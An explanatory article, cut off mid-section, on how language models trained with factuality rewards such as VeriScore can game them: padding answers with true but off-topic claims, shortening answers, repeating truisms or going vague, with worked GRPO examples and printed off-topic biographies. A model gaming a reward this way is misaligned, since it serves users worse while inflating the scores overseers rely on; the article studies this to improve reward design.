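# True but off-topic answers: how language models can exploit factuality rewards, and what relevance checks do about it

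## What is a factuality score, and how does a model come to be trained on one?

A large language model writes text by predicting one word fragment after another, and its false statements read as fluently as its true ones. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations. They are easy to catch when the answer is a single name or date, because a checker can compare it with a known correct answer. An answer of several paragraphs is harder to check, because it may contain dozens of statements, some right and some wrong, and nobody has a list of everything a good answer should contain. To compute a factuality score without such a list, a checker breaks the answer into single statements, looks each one up, and counts how many the evidence supports.

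Developers first used these scores to compare finished models, and later began to train models on them. The score counts true statements, usually regardless of whether they answer the question, so a model in training can raise its score by writing many correct things about something else. This weakness matters less when developers are only comparing finished models.

### Scoring an answer

The method goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who split model-written biographies into short statements, each with one piece of information, and computed the share that Wikipedia supported. They scored these statements instead of whole sentences because a sentence often mixes supported and unsupported information, as 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies did. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. Human checking cost about $4 per answer, so they also built an automatic version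 that uses a search component and a language model.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, adapted the idea to questions of many kinds, with Google Search in place of Wikipedia. Their metric serves as the running example here. Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Marie Curie and a model gives this (invented) answer:

"Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. With her husband Pierre she discovered polonium and radium in 1898. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905. Her life was a lamp in a dark room."

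The first step is extraction. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, and it also sees up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence so that it can replace "she" with "Marie Curie". It writes out the verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the times and places needed to identify it. The second sentence gives two claims, one about polonium and one about radium. The part about the lamp gives none, because VeriScore skips opinion, advice and fiction. The whole answer gives four claims.

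The program then searches Google for each claim, word for word, and keeps up to ten results with their titles and snippets. A language model compares the claim with those results and labels it supported if they back every part of it, and unsupported otherwise. The claim about Curie is unsupported because it gives the wrong year for her physics prize, which she won in 1903.

A claim labelled "unsupported" is not necessarily false. When annotators working for Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for under 3%; the evidence on the rest was inconclusive. The metric treats contradicted and inconclusive claims alike, so a true but obscure claim counts the same as an invented one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) later had two annotators label 300 claims by hand. Where the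 annotators reached a consensus, VeriScore matched it on 84% of claims. It was right for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so the score probably understates how much of an answer is true.

T is the number of claims extracted from an answer, and F is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. The Curie answer has T = 4 and F = 3, so its factual precision (F/T) is 0.75 and its detail level (F) is 3.

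Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. VeriScore therefore adds recall, the smaller of 1 and F/K, where K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. Song and colleagues set K for each kind of question to the median number of claims that a pool of models produced, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot requests. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. The table compares the Curie answer with two other imaginary biographies at K = 26.

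| Answer | T | F | Precision | Recall at 26 | F1@26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Curie answer | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| One true claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| A long answer | 35 | 26 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

As long as F does not exceed K, the formula reduces to 2F/(T + K), so another supported claim always raises the score. Song and colleagues acknowledged that this favours long answers, and that a short, direct reply scores lower when other models pad theirs with extra information.

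F1@K also depends on the choice of K. When Amatya and colleagues rescored one fixed set of biographies with values of K taken from different pools of models, the same untrained model's score fell from 0.442 at K = 5 to 0.331 at K = 29. For similar reasons, Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) dropped recall in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and reported precision and detail level side by side. They also objected that recall can exceed 1, although VeriScore's published formula caps it at 1. They are right, though, in their main objection that a median of what models happened to write is a poor estimate of how much there is to say.

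### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards instead of copying example answers. The model writes a complete answer, called a rollout, to a training question, and a program assigns the answer a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more probable. A factuality reward is one that the program computes from a factuality score.

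Most of the recent work uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards with each other, so it needs no outside standard for what counts as a good reward. Xilun Chen and colleagues sample four answers. If these receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6, and the algorithm weights each answer by its difference from that mean, here +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Training then makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that also divides each difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Both versions limit how much a single update can change the model and penalize it for drifting from a fixed earlier copy.

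GRPO receives no information about why one answer scored higher than another. If the best of four rollouts scored well because it switched to a topic the model knows more about, GRPO reinforces that switch along with everything else in the answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse, that developers collect before training. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. DPO is an offline method because the pairs stay fixed while the model changes, whereas GRPO is online and scores new answers from the current model at every step.

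Factuality training began offline, with answers scored before training started, so the scorer's speed hardly mattered. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used factuality scores to build preference pairs, and *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did the same within a general recipe for training assistants. Online training has to wait for every score, and the original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Xilun Chen and colleagues cut that to under five seconds, mostly by running steps in parallel. Their version extracts claims from all sentences in one batch, sends out searches without waiting for each reply, and verifies all the claims at the same time. Reaching that speed also required 32 high-end GPUs for the scoring alone.

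Their training set had about 4,000 questions, so four rollouts per question would produce about 16,000 answers. Scoring these one at a time would take 22 days at two minutes per answer, or 22 hours at five seconds. Tong Chen and colleagues still describe retrieval and verification as a likely bottleneck in training, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is another attempt at a faster metric.

Any reward of this sort only approximates what its designers want, so a model can raise its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This is called reward hacking. The reward alone can't be used to detect it, because the reward rises whether or not the model has improved as intended, so researchers need a second measurement, usually the win rate. A judge, normally another language model, compares the trained model's answer with a reference answer, often from the same model before training, and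 picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. At 50%, the judge has no overall preference. A figure well below that is a warning, but it doesn't show whether the answers became duller, shorter or less relevant.

An early warning came from Lin and colleagues, who trained one model on preference pairs chosen only for factuality and another on pairs chosen for how well the answers followed instructions. The factuality model made fewer errors per biography (23.9 against 35.0) but also gave fewer correct facts (19.8 against 24.6). On general instructions, it won only 40.8% of comparisons with the other model.

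### The short-answer exploit

Min and colleagues warned in the original FActScore paper that a model could raise its precision by stating fewer facts or by abstaining (saying that it does not know). An answer consisting of one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer consisting of fifty correct facts, and it is far easier to produce.

A model can raise its average precision by stopping early, because it keeps the claims it is surest of and leaves out its guesses. Min and colleagues found that errors become more frequent towards the end of an answer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) confirmed that longer answers have lower precision, and traced the decline mainly to the model running out of things it knows.

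Selecting answers for precision alone is enough to make a model's answers less detailed. Xilun Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, write ten answers to each training question, then fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. Average precision across six test sets rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

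In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models online with a factuality reward that was 1 only if every claim in the answer was correct, minus small penalties for bad formatting and too little content. This rule favours short answers even if all claims are equally reliable. If each claim is 90% likely to be correct and errors are independent, a one-claim answer passes 90% of the time and a fifty-claim answer about 0.5% of the time. One of their models, Qwen3-4B, went from 16.6 claims per biography to 5.2, and the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2%. These figures imply that false claims fell from about 11.8 to 2.5 per answer, and correct ones from about 4.8 to 2.7. Some of the drop came from refusals, since the trained Qwen models declined roughly 30% of these questions.

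A shorter answer can, however, contain more correct claims. In a second run, Wang and colleagues had the model condense its reasoning into a summary and checked that summary. It made 8.0 claims per biography, of which 75.7% were correct. That is about 6.1 correct claims, more than the untrained model gave in an answer twice as long. The number of correct claims distinguishes this result from the exploit, while length and precision do not.

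Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested FAITH, a training method built around short factual questions. When asked for biographies, the FAITH model wrote three words on average, compared with 274 for the untrained model. Precision alone would have ranked it first of the six models compared, at 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, even though its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims. Its F1@K was by far the lowest. The model probably gave such short answers because its training data contained short answers, not because it was optimizing for precision.

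Designers addressed the problem by rewarding detail. FActScore already penalized answers with fewer than ten facts, and F1@K lowers the score of any answer with fewer than K supported facts. For their preference pairs, Xilun Chen and colleagues used only answers whose lengths were within about 10% of each other, so that DPO could not learn from the pairs to prefer shorter answers. For online training, they proposed a reward that combines precision and a relevance term with a detail term, log(1 + F), where F is the number of supported claims. Because of the logarithm, each further claim adds less than the last, but always something: going from 5 supported claims to 10 adds 0.61 before weighting, and going from 50 to 55 adds 0.09.

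Even their precision term favors answers with more correct claims. They compute it as F/(T + 1) to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims, so an answer consisting of one correct claim scores 0.5, while one consisting of fifty scores 0.98. That may be why the detail level rose to 30.0 in their online run on this term alone, despite their general warning that such training would shrink the answers.

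All these remedies for brevity depend on how much an answer contains, and the ones that count facts do so regardless of what the facts are about. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) even calls the recall half of F1@K "helpfulness", although its formula contains only F and K. Some metrics check relevance, but VeriScore, the one used for most of the figures above, does not. Its extraction step uses the user's question to help work out what pronouns refer to, and its verification step uses a claim and its search results to judge only whether the claim is true. Adding the sentence "Warsaw lies on the Vistula" to the Curie biography raises precision from 0.75 to 0.80 and F1@26 from 0.20 to 0.26, though the reader learns nothing more about Marie Curie.

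## How can a true answer to the wrong question earn a high reward?

Leon Wildes was a New York immigration lawyer, best known for defending John Lennon against deportation. In an early experiment, Xilun Chen and colleagues saw a model answer "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were "not readily available", and that it could provide more information on immigration law. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high factual precision and a high detail level, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

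A filler claim is one that the evidence supports but that does not help answer the question. Off-topic padding means filling an answer with such claims, and in extreme cases the whole answer addresses a different question.

Xilun Chen and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a model recites the same Wikipedia article in response to every question. The model would be useless but would score very highly on both precision and detail. If the article contained sixty claims and a search supported all of them, the model would get the same near-perfect score whether the user had asked about Leon Wildes or volcanoes.

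GRPO would do little to correct a model that had reached this state. Four recitations of one article earn equal rewards, so each reward equals the group mean. Only the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model would pull it back. But training is unlikely to get that far, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes, and an ordinary chatbot almost never responds to a question with an unrelated encyclopedia article. A chatbot is much more likely to offer related information, as in the Wildes answer, so an exploit could plausibly start there.

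### What the precision term rewards

Amatya and colleagues rewrite Xilun Chen and colleagues' precision term, F/(T + 1), as factual precision multiplied by T/(T + 1). This form shows that the term rewards longer answers, because at any fixed precision above zero it increases with the number of claims. The table shows this for answers with no unsupported claims.

| Claims, all supported | Factual precision | F/(T + 1) |
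|---|---|---|
| 0 (an abstention) | undefined | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Xilun Chen and colleagues set the weight of their separate detail bonus to zero for their main model, so this term was the model's only explicit reward for quantity. An abstention earns 0, the same as an answer with no supported claims. An answer with one supported claim among fifty earns 0.02, which is more than an abstention earns.

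A little algebra shows which claims are worth adding. Suppose an answer has F supported claims out of T, and the model could add one more claim that has a probability p of being supported. The expected change in the reward is

(p(T + 1) − F) / ((T + 1)(T + 2)),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than F/(T + 1). In other words, a further claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being supported is higher than the reward the answer already has. What the claim is about makes no difference.

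If the evidence supports 12 of the 28 claims in an answer about an obscure person, the reward is 12/29, or 0.41. These counts are realistic, because the untrained model's biographies in Amatya and colleagues' tests averaged 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6. Padding the answer with ten safe facts about the person's profession brings it to 22 supported claims out of 38 and raises the reward to 22/39, or 0.56.

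The reward is even higher if the answer leaves out the person altogether. An answer about the profession alone, with 26 of 27 claims supported, earns 0.93, while adding the same 27 claims to the honest attempt's original 28 earns only 0.68. Adding a fact about the person to the off-topic answer would lower its expected reward, even if the model were 90% sure of the fact.

The 1 added to T also lowers the reward for short, honest answers. If the Wildes answer had stopped after its first sentence, it would have earned only 0.50. The model would have needed thirteen correct claims about Wildes, and no wrong ones, to match the 0.93 of the off-topic answer. So adding the 1 discourages the short-answer exploit but encourages off-topic padding, at least when the model knows only one or two facts about the subject.

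*From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a paper on training with question-specific checklists, warns that rewards of this kind can encourage "grounded verbosity" without identifying what the answer to a particular prompt is missing.

### Four answers to the same question

The next example uses invented numbers to show one GRPO update. A user asks for a biography of an obscure garden designer, and the model writes four answers. Two are honest attempts with many errors, one describes the profession of garden design, and one says only that the model does not know the person. The rewards below do not include a bonus for relevance.

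| Answer | F | T | Reward | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 12 | 28 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| On topic | 12 | 28 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Off topic | 26 | 27 | 0.93 | +0.49 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.44 |

The mean reward is 0.44. Only the off-topic answer scores above it, so the update makes that answer more likely and the other three less likely. The update penalizes the abstention most, though it is arguably the best response from a model with so little knowledge. Versions of GRPO that also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards change the size of each reward's difference from the mean but not its sign.

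Training mildly discourages the two honest attempts only because the off-topic answer raises the group's mean reward. If the model had written a third attempt of the same quality instead, the mean would have been 0.31, and each of the three would have gained 0.10.

Such an answer can have an effect even if it is rare. If a model changes the subject in 5% of its answers to questions of this kind, about 19% of groups of four will contain at least one answer that does. The sentence that turns from the person to the general topic is probably the most reusable part of what GRPO then reinforces, because "I can provide some general information about" fits any subject the model doesn't know, while facts about garden design help with few other questions.

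### What the model writes about instead

Amatya and colleagues printed five real answers of this sort from their reproduction of Xilun Chen and colleagues' method, all in response to requests for biographies.

| Subject of the question | Subject of the answer | Link between them | Factuality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, garden designer | What garden designers do, with some famous examples | Profession | 0.93 |
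| Shaolin, humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | Same name | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The Greek and German origins of the two names | Etymology | 0.75 |
| Kubota Beisen | Japanese art of the Edo and Meiji periods | Historical period | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | Kiri Te Kanawa, the opera singer | Similar name | 0.67 |

The factuality reward here is F/(T + 1), so the Suarez answer must have contained at least thirteen claims to reach 0.93. Many of those claims took little knowledge to write. For example, VeriScore extracted four claims from the statement that garden designers plan gardens with the climate, the soil type and a desired look in mind, and labelled all four supported.

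All five answers include an admission that the model has little or no information about the person, and the Suarez answer includes one at both the beginning and the end. A reader would therefore not be deceived about the change of subject, but would still be poorly served. An admission of this kind normally contains no verifiable claim, so it doesn't change F or T. The Suarez answer earned 0.93 because it also gave general information about gardens. The admissions alone would have earned 0.

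Amatya and colleagues also report a relevance reward for each answer, which is 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. All five answers received 0. These scores could not have influenced training, because the answers come from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake. The examples were chosen to illustrate the problem. They show that real answers of this kind can earn high rewards, but not how often a model writes them or whether it learned to do so from the reward.

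The links in the table differ in how easily a checker could spot the substitution. Nobody would mistake a claim about soil types for one about Diego Suarez. A namesake is harder to spot because the claims may carry the same name that the user asked about. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes this problem in FActScore, using two men called Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. FActScore checks each fact separately, so a paragraph that combines the two men's lives can score 100% even though it describes no real person. The Shaolin and Te Kanawa answers at least make clear that they have changed the subject. An answer that described the wrong Dick Hanley without saying so would earn the same reward and do the reader more harm.

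### Why ignorance makes the switch worthwhile

All five questions are about people the model knew little about. This fits the reward arithmetic, because honest attempts to answer questions about obscure people score badly, and that is when changing the subject raises the reward most.

In 2023, Min and colleagues found that precision fell as the people in the questions became less well known. This happened even with PerplexityAI, which searches the web; its precision showed a relative drop of 50%. Newer models score higher but have the same weakness. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) tested models on rivers, disasters and cars of varying popularity. GPT-5 (2025) scored 0.74 to 0.88 on well-known subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones. A much weaker Llama model fell from 0.39 to 0.15 on rivers and from 0.48 to 0.18 on disasters, but its score on cars hardly changed.

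For a long answer, F/(T + 1) is almost the same as precision, so these scores roughly show how much a model could gain by changing the subject. GPT-5 could gain at most 0.12 to 0.26 by switching from a well-known subject to one it knew perfectly, and at most 0.37 to 0.50 by switching from an obscure one. A more knowledgeable model has less to gain, but the incentive disappears only for subjects on which it makes no mistakes.

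In these training experiments, a model could roughly double its reward by switching from an obscure person to an ordinary general topic, because its precision was much higher on general topics to begin with. Xilun Chen and colleagues and Amatya and colleagues both trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, Xilun Chen and colleagues measured its precision at 25.9% on biographies and 60.0% on LongFact, a set of questions about concepts and objects in many fields. Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% on biographies and 61.8% on general fact-seeking instructions.

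It could do even better than that, because a model that chooses its own topic can also choose its facts. A biography should say when and where the person was born, so a model that doesn't know must guess or leave this out. An unrequested introduction to garden design doesn't have to include any particular fact, so the model can include only statements that are almost certainly true. To do this, the model needs some sense of what it knows, and the admissions in the five answers suggest that it has one, at least for whole subjects.

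### Repetition and truisms

A model can also raise its factuality score while staying on topic, by repeating itself or stating the obvious. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, illustrate both with a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times. Each copy counts as a supported claim, so the precision is perfect. The claim is also obvious, since a reader could guess it about anyone who has a biography. When Jiang and colleagues trained models to write obvious or repetitive text, precision rose above 80% although the text conveyed no substantial knowledge.

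VeriScore doesn't prevent repetition either. Amatya and colleagues found that, in an answer about Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore had extracted two nearly identical claims that she was a community leader and counted both as supported.

An answer that changes the subject may contain no repetition and no truisms. "Kiri Te Kanawa was born in Gisborne in 1944" is specific and informative, and you can tell whether it is off topic only by comparing it with the question. Finding repetition requires comparing the claims with each other, and finding truisms requires comparing them with what anyone could have guessed. A filter built for one of these problems may therefore miss the others.

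The filter that Jiang and colleagues propose, for example, removes claims that follow from other claims and weights each remaining claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only generic statements such as "this is a person". A fact about the Shaolin Temple is quite surprising by that standard, so it would keep a high weight in a biography of a humorist. Jiang and colleagues evidently saw this gap, because they offer an additional factor that sets the weight to zero if a separate judgment finds the source sentence irrelevant. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a paper on models that answer from supplied documents, has a "vacuity test" that checks each sentence against the question alone to remove trivially true claims. This test would probably also keep the facts about Kiri Te Kanawa, since nobody could infer them from a question about Rangi.

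The categories overlap. "Garden designers design and plan gardens" is both a truism and off topic in a biography of Diego Suarez. A good filter for truisms would have removed that part of the answer, but it would have been less effective against the list of famous garden designers.

### What theory predicts when a reward omits something

An error-free biography and an error-free essay on garden design can earn the same factuality reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a set of behaviours with the same score an equivalence class, and they argue that training pushes a model towards whichever member is easiest to produce. They present this as a hypothesis, and the theorems about closely related situations rest on assumptions that only partly fit this case.

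The best-known result is from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which describes the state of the world by L attributes and assumes a person who wants more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. An optimizer receives a proxy for what the person wants, which rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

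Their first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower an ignored attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that counts. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been the best one.

The second theorem shows that optimizing the proxy will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that moving the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

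In a factuality reward, the number of supported claims counts and relevance is ignored. The first theorem would then predict answers with no relevance at all, which is the model that recites one article. How much of this carries over depends on the assumptions:

- **Competition for resources.** This holds for obscure subjects, where the model has few reliable facts and every relevant claim it risks takes the place of a safer one. It fails for famous subjects. A model that knows thirty facts about Marie Curie earns 0.97 for stating them, as much as for thirty facts about anything else, so the reward gives it no reason to leave the topic.
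- **Complete optimization.** The theorems describe an optimizer that gets as close as possible to the highest value of the proxy. Xilun Chen and colleagues went through their training questions once, and GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model happens to write.
- **No protection for what the proxy ignores.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the optimizer has to keep the ignored attributes constant, gains on the proxy can be real gains for the person. GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier model works loosely in this direction, but it discourages every kind of change and does not protect relevance in particular.
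- **A sufficiently low minimum.** An irrelevant answer wastes the reader's time, but its relevance cannot fall below zero. The prediction of unlimited harm therefore doesn't apply, and the worst outcome on this score is a useless answer.

In a later paper, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) make a milder prediction that seems closer to what a briefly trained language model would do. They consider an agent that divides limited effort among several kinds of quality, none of which can be negative. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the designer's real goals, which it has absorbed to some degree. They prove that it puts no more effort than it ideally should into the qualities the evaluation misses, and strictly less under some further conditions, though it does not necessarily abandon them.

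An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose accuracy and relevance matter equally, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of effort is then half and half. Now suppose the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the real goals, but the evaluation covers only accuracy. Relevance then counts half as much as accuracy in the agent's decisions and gets a fifth of the effort instead of half.

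"Effort" only loosely describes what a language model does when it writes an answer, and nobody has measured how strongly such a model responds to the evaluation rather than to its earlier training. Wang and Huang also compare the agent with an ideal one rather than with the same model before training, so their theorem is compatible with relevance falling, staying the same or rising during training, as long as it stays below the ideal.

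## Does training on a factuality reward produce such answers in practice?

The most direct test would be to train a model on a factuality reward with no relevance term and count its filler claims before and after. Amatya and colleagues came close to this, but their training run was too short to raise the reward. In the two studies where training clearly made answers more factual, the researchers measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers, and that rate fell, but they did not count filler claims.

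### More facts, fewer wins

Xilun Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on its own most precise answers, as described earlier, which also taught it to write out its reasoning before answering. They then trained it with GRPO. To find out what each part of their reward did, they repeated the GRPO stage with some parts removed, and two of the resulting models were trained without the relevance term. They also trained a model with DPO instead of GRPO.

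The six test sets contain nearly 1,800 questions that call for long factual answers. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, compared each answer with the untrained model's answer to the same question. The table gives averages over the six sets.

| Model | Factual precision | Detail level | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then GRPO on precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
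| Fine-tuned, then GRPO on precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO on precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

The model trained on precision and detail scores best in the table on the factuality measures, but the judge preferred its answers least often. Fine-tuning alone left the win rate at about half, so the second stage of training caused the drop. With this many questions, sampling chance should move the average by no more than two or three points.

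Xilun Chen and colleagues took the 43.5% as a sign that some of the facts had become less relevant. After examining the answers of the model with the detail bonus more closely, they concluded that it had inflated both measures by adding true but less relevant general statements. They gave no count of these statements. The one off-topic answer they describe, about Leon Wildes, came from an earlier experiment.

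The results partly support their reading. The model had no access to documents, so it can't have learned many new facts in training, yet it made 63% more supported claims afterward. Longer answers are usually less precise, but here precision and detail rose together, which suggests that the added claims were easier ones. They could also be relevant facts that the model already knew but used to leave out. For example, in an answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the paper's main model gave the correct address, which the untrained model had omitted.

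The difference between the two GRPO models is harder to interpret. The detail bonus had a weight of only 0.01, so going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims added about 0.002 to the reward. The accompanying rise in precision added about twenty times as much. The bonus seems too small to have caused the further 6.6-point drop in win rate, and the paper reports only one run for each reward, so the two runs may have diverged partly by chance. The drop in win rate from the untrained model in both runs is better evidence than the gap between them.

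The paper also gives the DPO model's results for each test set. If padding caused the losses, the win rate should have fallen most on subjects the model had learned little about, where a real attempt to answer the question scores badly.

| Test set | Precision, untrained → DPO | Detail level, untrained → DPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-Hard (difficult questions) | 22.2% → 50.9% | 7.8 → 16.4 | 30.1% |
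| Biographies | 25.9% → 46.6% | 10.3 → 12.1 | 48.3% |
| FAVA (information requests) | 48.3% → 70.5% | 30.7 → 26.6 | 33.7% |

On Factory-Hard, the model seems to have padded its answers. It could hardly answer these questions before training, and afterward it made twice as many supported claims but lost 70% of the comparisons. Biographies were nearly as difficult for it, yet its win rate barely changed on them. On FAVA, its answers contained fewer supported claims after training and still lost two-thirds of the comparisons, so added facts can't be the main reason for that loss.

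### A similar fall in other models

Tong Chen and colleagues trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with VeriScore as the reward, as a baseline for a reward of their own. They measured preference with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two sets of general instructions on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed outside model. A model's score before this training therefore needn't be 50%.

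| Model | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% → 40.6% | 54.7 → 42.2 | 18.7 → 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% → 46.9% | 41.7 → 38.4 | 12.6 → 11.7 |

The larger model lost almost a quarter of its AlpacaEval score. Longer training might have lowered the score further, since Tong Chen and colleagues stopped the VeriScore runs at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to limit the damage. The smaller model lost much less for a similar gain in factuality, but its training penalized drift from the original model three times as strongly, so this doesn't show that small models are safer.

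Reinforcement learning itself did not cause the loss. When the same group trained Qwen3-8B with a judge's rating of overall quality as the reward, its AlpacaEval score stayed at 55.0. VeriScore training worsened only open-ended answers. The model's results in mathematics and coding hardly changed, and it became slightly better at following instructions that a program can check (87.2 to 88.7 on the IFEval test).

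This reward was probably plain factual precision, with no relevance term, which would make the result comparable to the Llama runs above. Tong Chen and colleagues say that they follow Xilun Chen and colleagues, whose full reward includes a relevance term. However, they describe their baseline's reward as the share of extracted claims that documents support, and neither their main text nor their appendix mentions relevance or detail in connection with it.

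They say a model can exploit VeriScore by adding irrelevant facts or by making high-level statements that are trivially true. Their example comparison illustrates the second. The answer from the model trained with VeriScore is more general and less detailed than the one from a model trained with their own reward, but it stays on topic.

Tong Chen and colleagues' way of checking claims may even have discouraged changes of subject. They collected up to ten web pages for each training question in advance and apparently checked all answers against those pages. Web pages about a humorist called Shaolin are unlikely to confirm claims about the history of the Shaolin Temple, so the checking program would have counted such claims as unsupported. Bland statements about the right person would have passed more easily. In Xilun Chen and colleagues' training, by contrast, the program ran a fresh Google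 search for every claim, so it could find support for a true statement about anything.

One of their variants removed this obstacle. To avoid penalizing the model for failed searches, it rewarded the share of claims that the collected pages did not contradict, even if the pages did not support them. Tong Chen and colleagues report that the model exploited this reward by writing correct but less relevant statements, and that its AlpacaEval score fell. This is plausible because pages about a humorist would not contradict claims about a temple, so the reward would not penalize off-topic claims. This is the paper's most specific report of training making answers less relevant, but it also gives no count. The same rule would also have rewarded invented claims that no page mentioned.

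### Other reasons why a judge might prefer the old answers

A judge's preference for one answer over another doesn't show how many claims were off topic, and several other changes could have lowered these win rates.

A model that exploits the reward by writing short answers can also win fewer comparisons. In *From Refuse to Richness*, a model trained to have evidence for every sentence began writing much shorter answers within a few steps. Under a related reward, the same model's win rate on creative writing fell from 3.1% to 0.8%. Stories contain few facts to check, so padding probably doesn't explain that drop.

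Brevity doesn't explain the Llama results, however. The fine-tuned model made a quarter fewer supported claims than the untrained one and still won half its comparisons, while the GRPO models made more supported claims and lost. Brevity could still explain the Qwen3 results, because the AlpacaEval score corrects for a judge's general preference for long answers but not for the information that a short answer leaves out. But Tong Chen and colleagues' own all-or-nothing reward also led to shorter answers and left the score almost unchanged, so shortening doesn't necessarily lower the score.

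**Loss of invented detail.** The untrained Llama model made 22.1 unsupported claims per answer, and the two GRPO models made about 10. Many of the lost claims were presumably specific and false. In the Bellevue example, the untrained model invented a figure of over 170,000 emergency visits a year, while the paper's main model wrote only that the department was one of the busiest in New York. A judge that doesn't check facts might well find the untrained model's answer more informative. Tong Chen and colleagues give an example in which correcting a factual error raised a judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

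This probably accounts for some lost comparisons, but it can't explain the whole fall in the Llama study, because a run that added a relevance term made about as few unsupported claims (10.8) and won 54.4% of comparisons.

A judge may also react to headings, lists and tone. Arena-Hard adjusts its scores for differences in style, and Qwen3-8B still lost a fifth of its score there, so style is unlikely to be the main cause of that drop. The Llama win rates apparently have no such correction. AlpacaEval also consists mostly of requests that don't ask for facts. When researchers selected the fact-seeking ones for factuality tests, they kept 241 of 805. The score would therefore fall if training made the model's emails and stories duller, even if its factual answers stayed on topic.

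The answers may also become less useful because they stay close to their sources. *Copying Is Not Grounding* cites a study of AI search engines in which answers with more precise citations copied more from the sources and seemed less useful to readers. This matters less for the Llama and Qwen3 models, which were given no sources when they answered.

Vagueness is the hardest alternative to rule out. The main Llama model's answer about Bellevue also says that the hospital "has undergone significant transformations" over the years. This is true and about the right hospital, but it tells the reader almost nothing. A model that fills its answers with such sentences would gain precision and lose comparisons without leaving the topic. The descriptions in both papers fit vagueness about as well as they fit padding. Xilun Chen and colleagues describe "general" statements and Tong Chen and colleagues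 describe "high-level" ones, and in both cases the model replaces risky claims with safe ones.

A shift towards safe, less useful claims best explains the Llama models' lower win rates, and the researchers' own inspection suggests that some of those claims were off topic. For the Qwen3 models, the evidence points more towards vagueness, except in the variant that penalized only contradictions. Neither study shows how much of the loss came from irrelevance.

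### Counting the filler claims

To count irrelevant claims, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods, had each model answer the same questions, and used a language model to label every claim as relevant or irrelevant.

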